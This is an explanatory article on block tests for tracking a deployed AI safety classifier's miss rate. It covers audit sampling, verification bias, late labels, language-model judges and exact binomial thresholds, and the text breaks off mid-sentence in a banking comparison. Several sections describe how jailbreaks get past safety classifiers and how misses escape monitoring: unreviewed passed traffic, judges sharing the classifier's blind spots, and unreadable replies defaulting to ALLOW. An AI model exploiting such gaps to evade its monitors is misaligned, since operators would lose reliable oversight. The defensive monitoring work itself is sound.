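# Monitoring a deployed classifier's miss rate with block tests when attacks come in bursts

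## The miss rate and the idea of a block test

A safety classifier is an automated filter that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags those that break the operator's policy. Companies use such filters with large language models to keep users from getting help with, for example, malware or biological weapons. Before release, a developer can measure the classifier's miss rate, the fraction of attacks it should catch but doesn't, and promise that this rate will not exceed a stated limit, say 5%. A block test is a statistical check on whether that promise still holds once the classifier is in use. The operator groups attacks that reviewers have confirmed into equal-sized blocks in order of arrival, counts how many in each block the classifier missed, and raises an alarm when a count is too high for the promised rate.

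Deployed classifiers differ in what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier for dangerous biology requests to the company's Fable 5 model. The system sends flagged requests to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category of threat the response belongs to and whether the user may see it. The two stages count as one classifier when measuring the miss rate, because an attack that the fast stage classifies as ordinary traffic never reaches the reasoning model. If the fast stage misses 2% of attacks and the reasoning model misses 3% of those it receives, together they miss just under 5%.

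### What counts as a miss

An attack is a request or output that the classifier ought to flag under its operator's policy. The definition ignores motive, so a curious student who asks for a forbidden synthesis route has sent an attack. A miss is an attack that the classifier lets through, which statisticians call a false negative. The opposite error, a flag on harmless content, is a false positive. Suppose 100,000 items pass through a classifier in a month and 1,000 of them are attacks:

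| | Attacks (1,000) | Harmless items (99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 caught | 500 false positives |
| Passed | 50 misses | 98,500 correct passes |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of attacks, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Dividing by all traffic would give 0.05%, a figure that depends mostly on how rare attacks are. If the classifier gets worse and misses 100 of the 1,000, the miss rate doubles to 10%, but the share of correct verdicts falls only from 99.45% to 99.40%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, have the deployer promise a minimum for that share, which they call adherence. With attacks as rare as in the table, a classifier that caught none of them would still meet a minimum of 98%.

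The number of flags is no better a guide to the miss rate. As Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful traffic that a classifier misses is counted as passed, so it doesn't change the number of blocked items. Refusal rates have the same problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards), cites a refusal rate of 0.38% of production traffic for an earlier system. That figure is relevant to the burden on users but gives no information about misses.

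Counting misses requires finding the attacks among the items that the classifier passed. A case is an attack whose label reviewers have confirmed. Nobody reads all the traffic, so operators need another way to obtain cases, such as auditing a sample. How they do this is a separate problem.

### Where the nominal rate comes from

The nominal rate, written p0, is the miss rate promised at release. It has to include a margin above the miss rate measured in a pre-release test, because a classifier that misses 5% of the test attacks may have been lucky and may miss 7% of the next ones. An upper confidence bound on the miss rate provides this margin.

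Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, work this out for a guardrail that consists of a general-purpose language model under an instruction to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. In the simpler of their two procedures they run the guardrail on labelled attacks that played no part in its design, count the misses, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool from 1934. Given x misses among m attacks, the bound is the miss rate q that solves

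P(x or fewer misses in m attacks, if the true miss rate is q) = δ

where δ is the accepted chance of error, 10% in their experiments. At any miss rate above q, so good a result would have been less likely than δ. If q is no higher than the target, the guardrail passes. Over many repetitions with fresh test attacks, the bound would fall below the true miss rate at most one time in ten.

The margin depends heavily on the number of attacks. Jawad and colleagues aimed at miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, but the same formula works for 5%. At that target, a guardrail may miss at most 36 of the 903 attacks (4.0%) in one of their certification sets, and only 3 of the 149 (2.0%) in another. A developer who writes twenty versions of a guardrail and keeps the best has to be stricter, since one of the twenty may pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues correct for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates.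 With twenty candidates, the limit on 903 attacks falls from 36 misses to 28.

The nominal rate is therefore usually higher than the true miss rate at release. When the researchers redrew one dataset 50 times with a target miss rate of 20%, their adaptive procedure certified a guardrail in 49 of the draws. All 49 guardrails missed at most 20% of fresh attacks, and their average miss rate was 9%.

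The arithmetic assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from the mix of attacks the guardrail will face in use. Jawad and colleagues warn that a shift in the attack mix, the user population, or the model that does the judging can void the certificate, which also does not cover attackers who adapt. To test the effect of adaptation, they took 30 attacks, gave an imagined attacker up to 100 reworded versions of each, and counted a success if the guardrail allowed any version. A guardrail tuned for average accuracy, which missed 33% of attacks on the ordinary test, let through 80% of the 30 by the hundredth attempt. One certified at 10% stayed at or below 7%. This is encouraging, but 30 attacks are few, and the researchers treat the result as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. They conclude that certified guardrails are one layer of defence and "not a substitute for monitoring".

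### Why the promise needs rechecking

All the changes on that list, any of which would void the bound, happen in the normal running of a service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* starts from the premise that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically find new ways around defences that used to work. Developers also change the classifier. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. The company checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful content, but a bound computed for the old version would not apply to the new one.

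A change of settings can be enough to raise the miss rate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested reasoning models as monitors under a tight cap on output length. At 16 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), three models returned no valid scores in 100 tries, because their hidden reasoning used up the allowance before they produced an answer. Software that reads the empty reply as a default score then hides the failure. The guardrail that Jawad and colleagues built treats unreadable replies as ALLOW, so it would miss any attack that caused this failure.

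Operators get no error message when any of this happens. Leong notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% looks the same from outside until labels arrive, and periodic offline checks may take days or weeks to find the problem. Monitors that need no labels can react sooner, but they don't measure the miss rate. Leong's monitor compares recent classifier scores with a reference set, so it detects a change in the scores whether or not the classifier has become less accurate. Without recalibration, its false alarms also rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replayed recent conversations to estimate how often the model would break content policies, and it similarly warned that the estimates were imperfect, partly because production traffic drifts.

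The clearest argument for continued checking comes from the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk below some threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper argues that safeguards can weaken after release because many more people can then look for ways around them and share what they find. The developer therefore keeps a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) working throughout deployment, forecasts the risk a month ahead, and commits to correcting the deployment within one month if the forecast exceeds the threshold. It could improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. The safety case fails without this commitment, because evidence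 from before release cannot support a claim about the months after it.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary. A month is fast enough in their simulation because risk takes three months to cross the threshold after someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards. It would be far too slow if the same discovery let a user do serious damage within days. They measure safeguards by how long a red team needs to evade them, and their example doesn't include a block test. A block test would add evidence from attacks that real users send, but it would have to meet the same deadline. At 100 confirmed cases a week, a block of 200 takes two weeks to fill, which is half the month. At 20 a week it takes ten weeks, so the deadline passes before the operator has a single count.

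### One small example

Suppose reviewers confirm 400 cases and the operator divides them, in order, into four blocks of 100. A block is a run of n consecutive cases that does not overlap any other block, so here n = 100. At a nominal miss rate of 5%, a block should contain about 5 misses. The operator has set the alarm threshold, k, at 10 misses in advance. The blocks contain 4, 7, 5 and 11 misses, so only the last raises an alarm. The block with 7 should not raise one, because nearly a quarter of all blocks would contain 7 or more misses by chance at a true rate of 5%. Each block is tested separately, and the count restarts from zero with each new block.

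The operator is testing the null hypothesis that the miss rate is no higher than 5%. A null hypothesis is a claim that a test rejects only when the data are strong evidence against it. A false alarm is an alarm in a block when this hypothesis is true. For a block of 100 cases and a threshold of 10 misses, the binomial distribution gives a false alarm probability of 2.8% if the true miss rate is exactly 5%. The probability is 0.7% if the true rate is 4%, as it might well be for a classifier certified with a margin.

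Power is the chance of an alarm when the miss rate has risen to a stated higher value. If the miss rate has doubled to 10%, the block in the example has a 55% chance of raising an alarm, so the operator will often need to wait for another block. The detection delay is the number of cases between the rise and the alarm.

A block that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the promise holds. To certify 5% afresh from 100 cases, with the 10% chance of error used above, the operator could accept at most one miss, but the block test raises no alarm at nine or fewer. A count from two to nine therefore neither proves the promise nor refutes it. The gap exists because certification requires evidence that the miss rate is low, whereas the block test assumes the nominal rate and requires evidence that the true rate is higher.

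*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also uses the terms false alarm, power and detection delay, but for a monitor that watches a single answer as a model writes it. A false alarm there is a flag on a safe answer, whereas an alarm in a block test concerns the classifier itself. The delay is the fraction of the answer already written when the monitor flags it.

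All the probabilities in the example depend on the cases being independent. Two cases are independent if learning that the classifier missed one doesn't change the chance that it missed the other, as with two tosses of a coin.

A block test's usefulness to an operator depends on two things. The first is the size of the block. If the promised miss rate is 5% and the operator wants to catch a doubling to 10%, larger blocks distinguish the two rates more reliably. But they take longer to fill, and a classifier that has gotten worse keeps missing attacks in the meantime. Block sizes from 50 to 200 cases are enough to show most of this trade-off.

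Bursts also affect the test. A burst is a stretch of time in which attacks arrive much more densely than usual, and it often comes from a campaign, a set of related attacks that share a source or a technique. If someone finds a wording that gets past the classifier and sends it eleven times in an afternoon, the block that receives those cases will raise an alarm, even though the classifier has only one weakness. The risk model that Clymer and colleagues use for their safety case doesn't account for this, because it treats misuse attempts as independent and evenly spread over time. The simulation behind the one-month deadline further assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change the rate or spacing of attempts. They acknowledge that some of the risk model's assumptions are false, but hold that a developer can compensate by choosing conservative values.

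## Counting misses when most are never seen

The example with four blocks assumed 400 confirmed cases, but in practice obtaining the cases is harder than testing them. Reviewers can read everything the classifier flagged and confirm which items were attacks, but a miss looks like ordinary traffic until someone reads and labels it. If nobody reads passed items, the operator counts zero misses whether the miss rate is 5% or 50%. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) points out that accuracy can fall steeply without any detectable change in the inputs, so monitoring only the inputs doesn't solve this problem.

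### What a random audit finds

Suppose a million items contain 100 attacks and the classifier misses 5% of them. The five misses lie among almost a million passed items, so a reviewer reading passed items at random would find about one miss per 200,000. Reviewers would have to read about a million items, sampled at random from all traffic, to fill one block of 100 attacks.

A small sample can easily contain no attacks. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studied a check that a security team might run before replacing a network intrusion detector with a retrained one. Experts label 32 flows (records of network connections), and the team compares the two detectors on them. In simulations, the check still kept out harmful replacements when attacks made up about 5% of traffic. At 1%, with flows drawn at random, two-thirds of the samples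 contained no attack and the check no longer protected against harmful replacements. The researchers dropped an earlier claim of a better result, which had come from samples that always included an attack. Apart from sample size, another problem at 1% was that the alarm meant to trigger the check seldom went off. Regardless of the alarm, if attacks are a share π of traffic, finding one takes about 1/π random inspections, which is 100 at 1% and 10,000 in the example above.

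Reviewers also make mistakes, and rarity magnifies them. A labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as attacks adds about 1,000 false misses per million items to the five real ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the general formula. They work at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. If θ is the true share of violations, r the fraction of violations that the labeller recognises and f the fraction of harmless items wrongly marked, then

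measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the marked items are harmless. Missed attacks in the example are 200 times rarer than 0.1%, so more than 99% of the marked items would be harmless.

A second reader can check the thousand or so marked items with little effort. If the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, only about one false miss would remain. But Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are mostly borderline content and rarely innocent, so a second reader may well misjudge the same items. If the second reader repeats just 1% of the mistakes, ten false misses remain, twice the number of real ones.

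Operators can review fewer items by sampling suspicious ones more often. Pinterest draws each day's sample with probabilities that depend on an item's views and on a risk score from its other safety models, and every item has some chance of selection. The company then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability, so the suspicious items don't inflate the estimate. Sampling this way put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample for the same number of labels. When the researchers made the risk score less accurate in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its confidence interval widened by up to 63%.

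A classifier's own score is a poor guide to its misses. It may reveal attacks that fell just below the flagging threshold, but attacks using a new technique can score close to zero. Weighting misses to correct for unequal chances of selection also complicates the block test. A miss that had a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts as ten misses, and one that had a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as a thousand, so the total does not follow the binomial distribution used to set the alarm threshold. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping two samples. They looked for training examples among flows that had raised alerts, which reduced the work of finding each attack by a factor of 5 to 8, and used a separate random sample for the decision.

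### When reviewers check flagged items more often

An operator may well review every blocked item, since there are few of them, and only a sample of the rest. Suppose reviewers check all blocked items but 1% of passed ones. Out of 1,000 attacks they confirm the 950 that the classifier caught and, on average, half of one of the 50 that it missed. Misses then make up 0.5 out of 950.5 confirmed cases, or 0.053%. More generally, if reviewers check a fraction a of passed items and all blocked ones, a true miss rate m appears among the confirmed cases as

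am / (am + 1 − m)

With a = 1%, this gives:

| True miss rate | Misses as a share of confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 84% | 5.0% |

An operator who compared the miss rate among these cases with the promised 5% would see nothing wrong until the classifier missed about 84% of attacks. The test has to compare it with 0.053%, and at that rate a block of 100 cases is nearly useless. Even if a single miss raised the alarm, the false-alarm probability would be 5.1% and the power to detect a doubling of the classifier's miss rate only 10.5%. The operator would need about 9,500 confirmed cases to expect five misses among them.

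Alternatively, reviewers can check blocked items at the same 1% rate. This restores the 5% figure and the block of 100 but ignores 99% of the caught attacks. That loses little information, because misses are the scarce part of the count, and with either method reviewers must read about a million passed items to find five misses.

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a scan given to 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers after abnormal scans and 50 after normal scans,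 so the scan really missed about 43% of all cancers.

The correction is valid if the scan result alone determines a patient's chance of a biopsy, but the corrected miss rate changes a lot with each cancer found. It would be 23% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 13% if they had found one, and zero if they had found none. The 1% audit gives an even less stable estimate, because each miss it finds counts as 100. With 950 caught attacks, the estimated miss rate is 0% if the audit finds no misses and 9.5% if it finds one.

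How well items are reviewed matters as well as how often. The review article *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when positive results get a better follow-up examination than negative ones. An operator would make the same mistake by having experts check the blocked items and a cheaper labeller check the passed ones.

### Relying on reports

Instead of auditing passed items, some operators may count the misses that users or outside researchers report. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that this count is a minimum for the true number of misses if reviewers confirm each report under the same policy and evidence as the original decision. The minimum holds no matter who reports or how often, because every confirmed report is a real miss.

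In one example, a platform has a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, the platform missed at least 140,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 12.3%. That would show, without any sampling, that it had broken a promise to miss no more than 5%. Confirmed misses above about 5.3% of removals are enough to show this. The operator must count everything that other safeguards caught within the same scope, because leaving out catches makes the miss rate look higher than it is. It must also exclude corrections that weren't misses.

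A low count of reports doesn't prove that the classifier misses few attacks. Agarwal and colleagues would have the operator describe this result as "no contradiction detected", and they note that a fall in confirmed reports is not in itself an improvement. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with how much violating content users see, and Dobi and colleagues observe that some users don't report content they were looking for. This problem must be worse in private conversations with an AI model, where the only witness to a miss is often the person who sent the attack.

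Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two searches to estimate a total that includes items neither search found, a method called capture–recapture. If an audit finds 40 misses, reports reveal 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two searches must be independent. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for moderation errors because obvious errors are more likely to turn up in both searches, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

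### Blocks of cases or blocks of traffic

It would be simpler to divide traffic into blocks of a million items and count the misses in each. But that count depends on the number of attacks as well as on the classifier:

| | Attacks per million items | Miss rate | Misses per million items | Misses per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Wave of attacks | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 5 |
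| Worse classifier, fewer attacks | 50 | 10% | 5 | 10 |

The wave multiplies the misses in a block of traffic by ten although the classifier is no worse. In the last row the miss rate has doubled, but the block of traffic contains the usual five misses because attackers have been less active. A block of 100 cases gives the right answer in all three rows, provided the audit covers blocked and passed items equally. It also fills ten times as fast during the wave. (A wave may bring a different mix of attacks, or many copies of one attack, and then the miss rate itself can move.)

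Misses per item are still worth knowing because they measure how much harm gets through. Social media companies publish a similar figure called prevalence. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) cites Facebook's estimate that 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech, and recommends prevalence for tracking increases in violations. Prevalence is also hard to estimate when violations are rare, and Meta states in its explanation of the *prevalence metric* that it can give only an upper limit for some types of violation.

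Agarwal and colleagues point out a different weakness in dividing misses by the number of removals. The ratio can rise even when enforcement is no worse, because removals fall when a platform narrows a policy or moves part of its traffic to another filter.

### Labels that arrive late

Reviewers can confirm a caught attack in a day because they know from the flag where to look. A miss may surface weeks later, through an audit or a report. Suppose the delay is three weeks and the operator has just installed a new classifier. If the operator sorts cases by confirmation date, the old version's misses will count against the new one for three weeks. The bounds of Agarwal and colleagues require assigning each correction to the period of the original decision. For a block test, this means sorting cases by when the attack arrived.

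The operator also has to wait for labels before judging a block. If the true miss rate has doubled from 5% to 10% but half the misses have no label yet, 100 attacks yield 90 caught cases and 5 confirmed misses, an apparent rate of 5.3%. The operator can sometimes raise an alarm early, because more labels for a fixed set of items can only add confirmed misses, so a count that has reached the threshold won't fall back below it. A low count at the same stage is weak evidence that the miss rate is normal.

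Detection delay counted in cases doesn't include the time spent waiting for labels. If labels take three weeks, even a block that fills in two weeks gives its result after five weeks, too late for the one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

### Language-model judges

Language models can shorten the wait for labels. At Pinterest, human review took days to weeks. A model given a written policy and an expert-reviewed prompt now labels the daily sample in under 24 hours. The company checks the model against human labels before launch and keeps checking afterwards.

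Without such checks, an automated judge can fail badly. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. The judge flagged more suspected problems than these figures suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used the notes. An operator therefore needs to test the labels that are counted, because testing the model alone would not have exposed this fault.

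If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the measured share can be turned round:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from human-labeled items and adds a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate if the judge reports no defects, as in the batch of 100 conversations.

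When misses are rare, the correction fails even with a good judge. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of missed attacks, wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, and reads a million passed items with five misses among them. It marks about 1,004 items, and if the number of misses doubles to ten, it marks about 1,008. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 30, so the total can't reveal the doubling. The marks are useful only as a list of candidates for human review.

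The operator still needs to know what fraction of missed attacks the judge recognises. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 labelled positives are enough to measure a detection rate of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. At five misses per million items, collecting 100 of them by random sampling means reading 20 million passed items. Red-team attacks take far less work to collect, but they may be easier or harder for the judge to recognise than attacks in real traffic.

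A judge can also share the classifier's weaknesses, particularly if the two come from similar models or training data. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when a moderation system and its reviewers misread a policy in the same way, the errors disappear from the records and the check fails without anyone noticing. If a judge recognises every caught attack but only half of the missed ones, a true miss rate of 10% appears as 5.3%. Late labels produced the same underestimate, but waiting doesn't correct this one.

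### A fixed detector over ten months

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, avoided most of these problems by building a dataset of labeled, dated prompts. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, its miss rate, averaged over 28-day windows, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The miss rate over the whole period was 4.2%, so the detector would have met a promised maximum of 5% on average, despite exceeding it by the end.

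Each 28-day window contains about 360 jailbreaks on average, so the expected number of misses per window is below one at the start and about 20 at the end. A block test uses a fixed number of cases instead of a fixed length of time, and a block of 100 would have filled in about eight days.

The study is good evidence that an unchanged detector can get worse, but its figures are not a forecast for a live service. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, drew ten a day with probabilities based on the votes, and added a harmful request to each. With so few templates, groups of prompts are likely to be caught or missed together. The steady ten a day also rules out large bursts. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the dataset, far more than an operator should expect. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) observe in *Towards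 a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but not in benchmarks.

Piet and colleagues also tested a way to look for misses without reading everything. When a model gives a harmful answer, their system extracts the suspected jailbreak from the prompt, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the model complies with those too. It found about 43% of the jailbreaks that their main detector, which was retrained every week, had missed, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. In a million items with five misses, reviewers would read about 10,000 candidates and could expect to find two of the five, roughly 40 times as many as in a random audit of the same size. However, the misses it finds are not a random sample, because the method tests only attacks that produced a harmful answer.

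The weekly retraining used the detector's own outputs as labels and kept the miss rate at 0.3%, as low as retraining with human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. On two kinds of automated attack not in the dataset, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. Its own labels could not have been used to count the ones it missed, because it had labelled them all harmless.

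## The count test in one block

Once reviewers have confirmed the last case in a block, the operator has to decide whether chance could plausibly explain the number of misses. If the cases are independent and the classifier misses each one with probability p, the number of misses X in a block of n cases follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases out of n. Adding the probabilities of every miss count from k to n gives the upper tail, the chance of k or more misses.

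### Setting the alarm threshold

The operator first chooses a level, the highest false-alarm probability it will accept for a block. The alarm threshold k is the smallest count whose upper-tail probability, calculated at the nominal miss rate, is no larger than the level. If the true miss rate is below the nominal rate, the upper-tail probability is even smaller, so the false-alarm probability stays within the level.

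If the nominal miss rate is 5%, a block of 100 has a 2.8% chance of containing 10 or more misses, a 1.1% chance of 11 or more, and a 0.4% chance of 12 or more. The threshold for a test at the 1% level is therefore 12. The threshold of 10 in the earlier example corresponds to a level of about 3%. The test's power is the probability of reaching the threshold at a higher miss rate. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the power with a threshold of 12 is 30%.

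| Block size | Expected misses at 5% | Alarm threshold | False-alarm probability | Power at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 5 | 12 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 200 | 10 | 19 | 0.6% | 63% |

These powers are low because the average count in the smaller blocks stays below the threshold even when the miss rate doubles. A block of 100 then contains 10 misses on average, two below the threshold. The average exceeds the threshold only in the block of 200, where it is 20.

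*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) advises against interpreting a block that raises no alarm without knowing the test's power to detect the smallest change that matters in practice. It treats the result as uninformative if that power is below 80%. None of the three blocks reaches 80%, but the rule seems too strict for the largest one. A block of 200 stays below its threshold 99.4% of the time at the promised miss rate of 5% and 37% of the time at 10%, so a block with no alarm is 2.7 times as likely at 5% as at 10%. For a block of 50 the ratio is only 1.1, so the operator learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm.

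The binomial formula assumes that every case is equally likely to be missed, but some attacks are harder to catch than others. This does little harm as long as the cases are independent. Suppose the classifier always catches 50 of the cases in a block of 100 and misses each of the others with probability 10%. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the variance of the count is 4.5 instead of 4.75, so very high counts are slightly rarer than the binomial distribution predicts. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) relies on a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding to use the same test in simulations where the failure rate varies between settings. At the thresholds in that study, the binomial test of a 5% limit keeps its significance level when the limit applies to the average rate.

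### Why the real false-alarm probability is below the level

Misses come in whole numbers, so the operator can't choose a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. In a block of 100, the closest thresholds give 1.1% and 0.4%, and the rule requires the one that gives 0.4%. The test therefore has less power than it would at the 1% rate the operator accepted.

The loss is unusually large in this example because the next lower threshold only just breaks the 1% limit at all three block sizes. An operator who accepted a level of 1.25% could use thresholds of 7, 11 and 18, which would raise power from 12% to 23% in a block of 50, from 30% to 42% in a block of 100, and from 63% to 72% in a block of 200. Since 1% is only a convention, it makes sense to look at the probabilities on both sides of it when choosing the threshold. The operator should choose before seeing the counts, because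 otherwise it could pick whichever threshold gives the answer it prefers.

Whole-number counts also mean that a slightly larger sample can have less power, sometimes substantially less, according to the documentation of SAS, a statistics package. As the block grows, the threshold must eventually rise by one, and the false-alarm probability and the power both fall. With 317 cases, the threshold is 26, the false-alarm probability is 0.99%, and the power to detect a doubling is 88%. With 318 cases, a threshold of 26 would put the false-alarm probability just above 1%, so the threshold becomes 27 and power drops to 84%. Power therefore follows a sawtooth pattern as block size increases.

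### A formula for block size

An operator who wants a given power could calculate the exact probabilities for every block size until one is large enough. A formula based on the normal distribution gives a quick estimate:

n ≈ [ (z₁ √(p0(1 − p0)) + z₂ √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0) ]²

Here p1 is the higher miss rate that the operator wants to detect. A standard normal variable exceeds z₁ with probability equal to the level, and z₂ with probability equal to the accepted chance of no alarm. For a level of 1% and a power of 90%, z₁ is 2.33 and z₂ is 1.28. At miss rates of 5% and 10%, the expression in square brackets is (0.507 + 0.384) / 0.05 = 17.8, and its square is about 318 cases.

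*Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges that such sample-size derivations use the normal distribution even though the count follows a binomial one. This approximation works badly when misses are rare, because a binomial distribution with a low p has a longer tail on the high side, so the normal curve underestimates the chance of a high count. For blocks of 50, 100 and 200, the normal approximation gives thresholds of 7, 11 and 18. Each is too low by one miss and has a real false-alarm probability above 1%.

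One NIST criterion is that the sample should be large enough to expect at least five defectives and five non-defectives. That means at least 100 cases at a nominal rate of 5%, and 500 at 1%. At the 5% rate, blocks of 100 and 200 meet the criterion but still get the wrong threshold, so it isn't strict enough for a significance level as low as 1%.

The estimate of 318 cases is also too low, because a block of that size has a power of 84%, as calculated above, not 90%. The smallest block that reaches 90% has 346 cases, but power dips below 90% again at 349 and stays above it only from 368 onwards. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, allow for these dips. They audit companies that resell access to language models, to check whether customers get the model they pay for. Their test for partial substitution counts the replies that look untypical of the advertised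 model and sets its threshold by the same rule as the block test. They choose the smallest number of queries for which power meets the target at that number and at every larger one. In the example, this would give 368 cases.

Designers of clinical trials have met the same problem. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, recommends exact binomial tables because designs based on the normal approximation can produce contradictory results. Investigators may accept the higher of two success rates even though the final confidence interval still includes the lower one, which the trial was meant to rule out. The normal formula is useful for a first guess, but there is little reason to rely on it for the final design because a computer can check the exact probabilities in well under a second.

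### Exact bounds and Hoeffding's bound

An alarm tells the operator that the miss rate is probably above 5% but not how far above. A confidence bound adds this information. Before release, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the miss rate. For an alarm, the operator needs the corresponding lower bound, which is the miss rate q that solves

P(x or more misses in n cases, if the true miss rate is q) = level

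At a level of 1%, the lower bound on the miss rate is 5.6% after 12 misses in a block of 100 and 4.9% after 11. The block test raises an alarm exactly when the lower bound is at or above the nominal rate, because both use the same binomial tail. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalent result for upper bounds: a system passes certification exactly when the lower tail at the target error rate is small enough.

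Clopper–Pearson bounds are called exact because they use the binomial distribution itself, with no approximation. They are still cautious, for the same whole-number reason as the test. A common alternative is Hoeffding's bound, which adds a margin to the observed rate:

upper bound = x/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. It is easy to calculate and works for any independent measurements between 0 and 1. But the margin is the same whether the observed rate is 5% or 50%, so it has to be wide enough for the most variable case. A single yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 when its probability is 50% and only 0.22 when its probability is 5%. Hoeffding's bound ignores this difference and so wastes most of the information in a sample where misses are rare.

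Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured the cost. They audited error limits for detectors of abnormal machine sounds and AI-generated images. In one check they simulated 200 cases with a true error rate of 10% and calculated 95% upper bounds. Over 200 repetitions, the Hoeffding bound averaged 18.7% and the Clopper–Pearson bound 14.3%. The gap widens at lower rates. To certify a limit of 10% from a sample without a single error, Hoeffding's method needs 380 cases and Clopper–Pearson 73. At a limit of 5% the figures are 1,520 and 149. (These numbers are high because Zhou and Wang divide a 10% chance of error among 200 candidate settings. For one setting fixed in advance, 461 and 45 cases would be enough at 5%.)

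A block test based on Hoeffding's bound would be nearly useless. In a block of 100 at the 1% level, the margin is 15 percentage points, so the alarm threshold would be 21 misses instead of 12. The power to detect a doubling of the miss rate would fall from 30% to less than 0.1%.

### The same test in banking

Bank supervisors have used this kind of test since the 1990s. A bank's value-at-risk at the 1% level is the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, according to its model. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A trading day corresponds to a case, an exception to a miss, and 1% to the nominal rate.

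Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two miss rates explain the same count: the rate actually observed and the nominal rate. In the notation used for the block test, the statistic is

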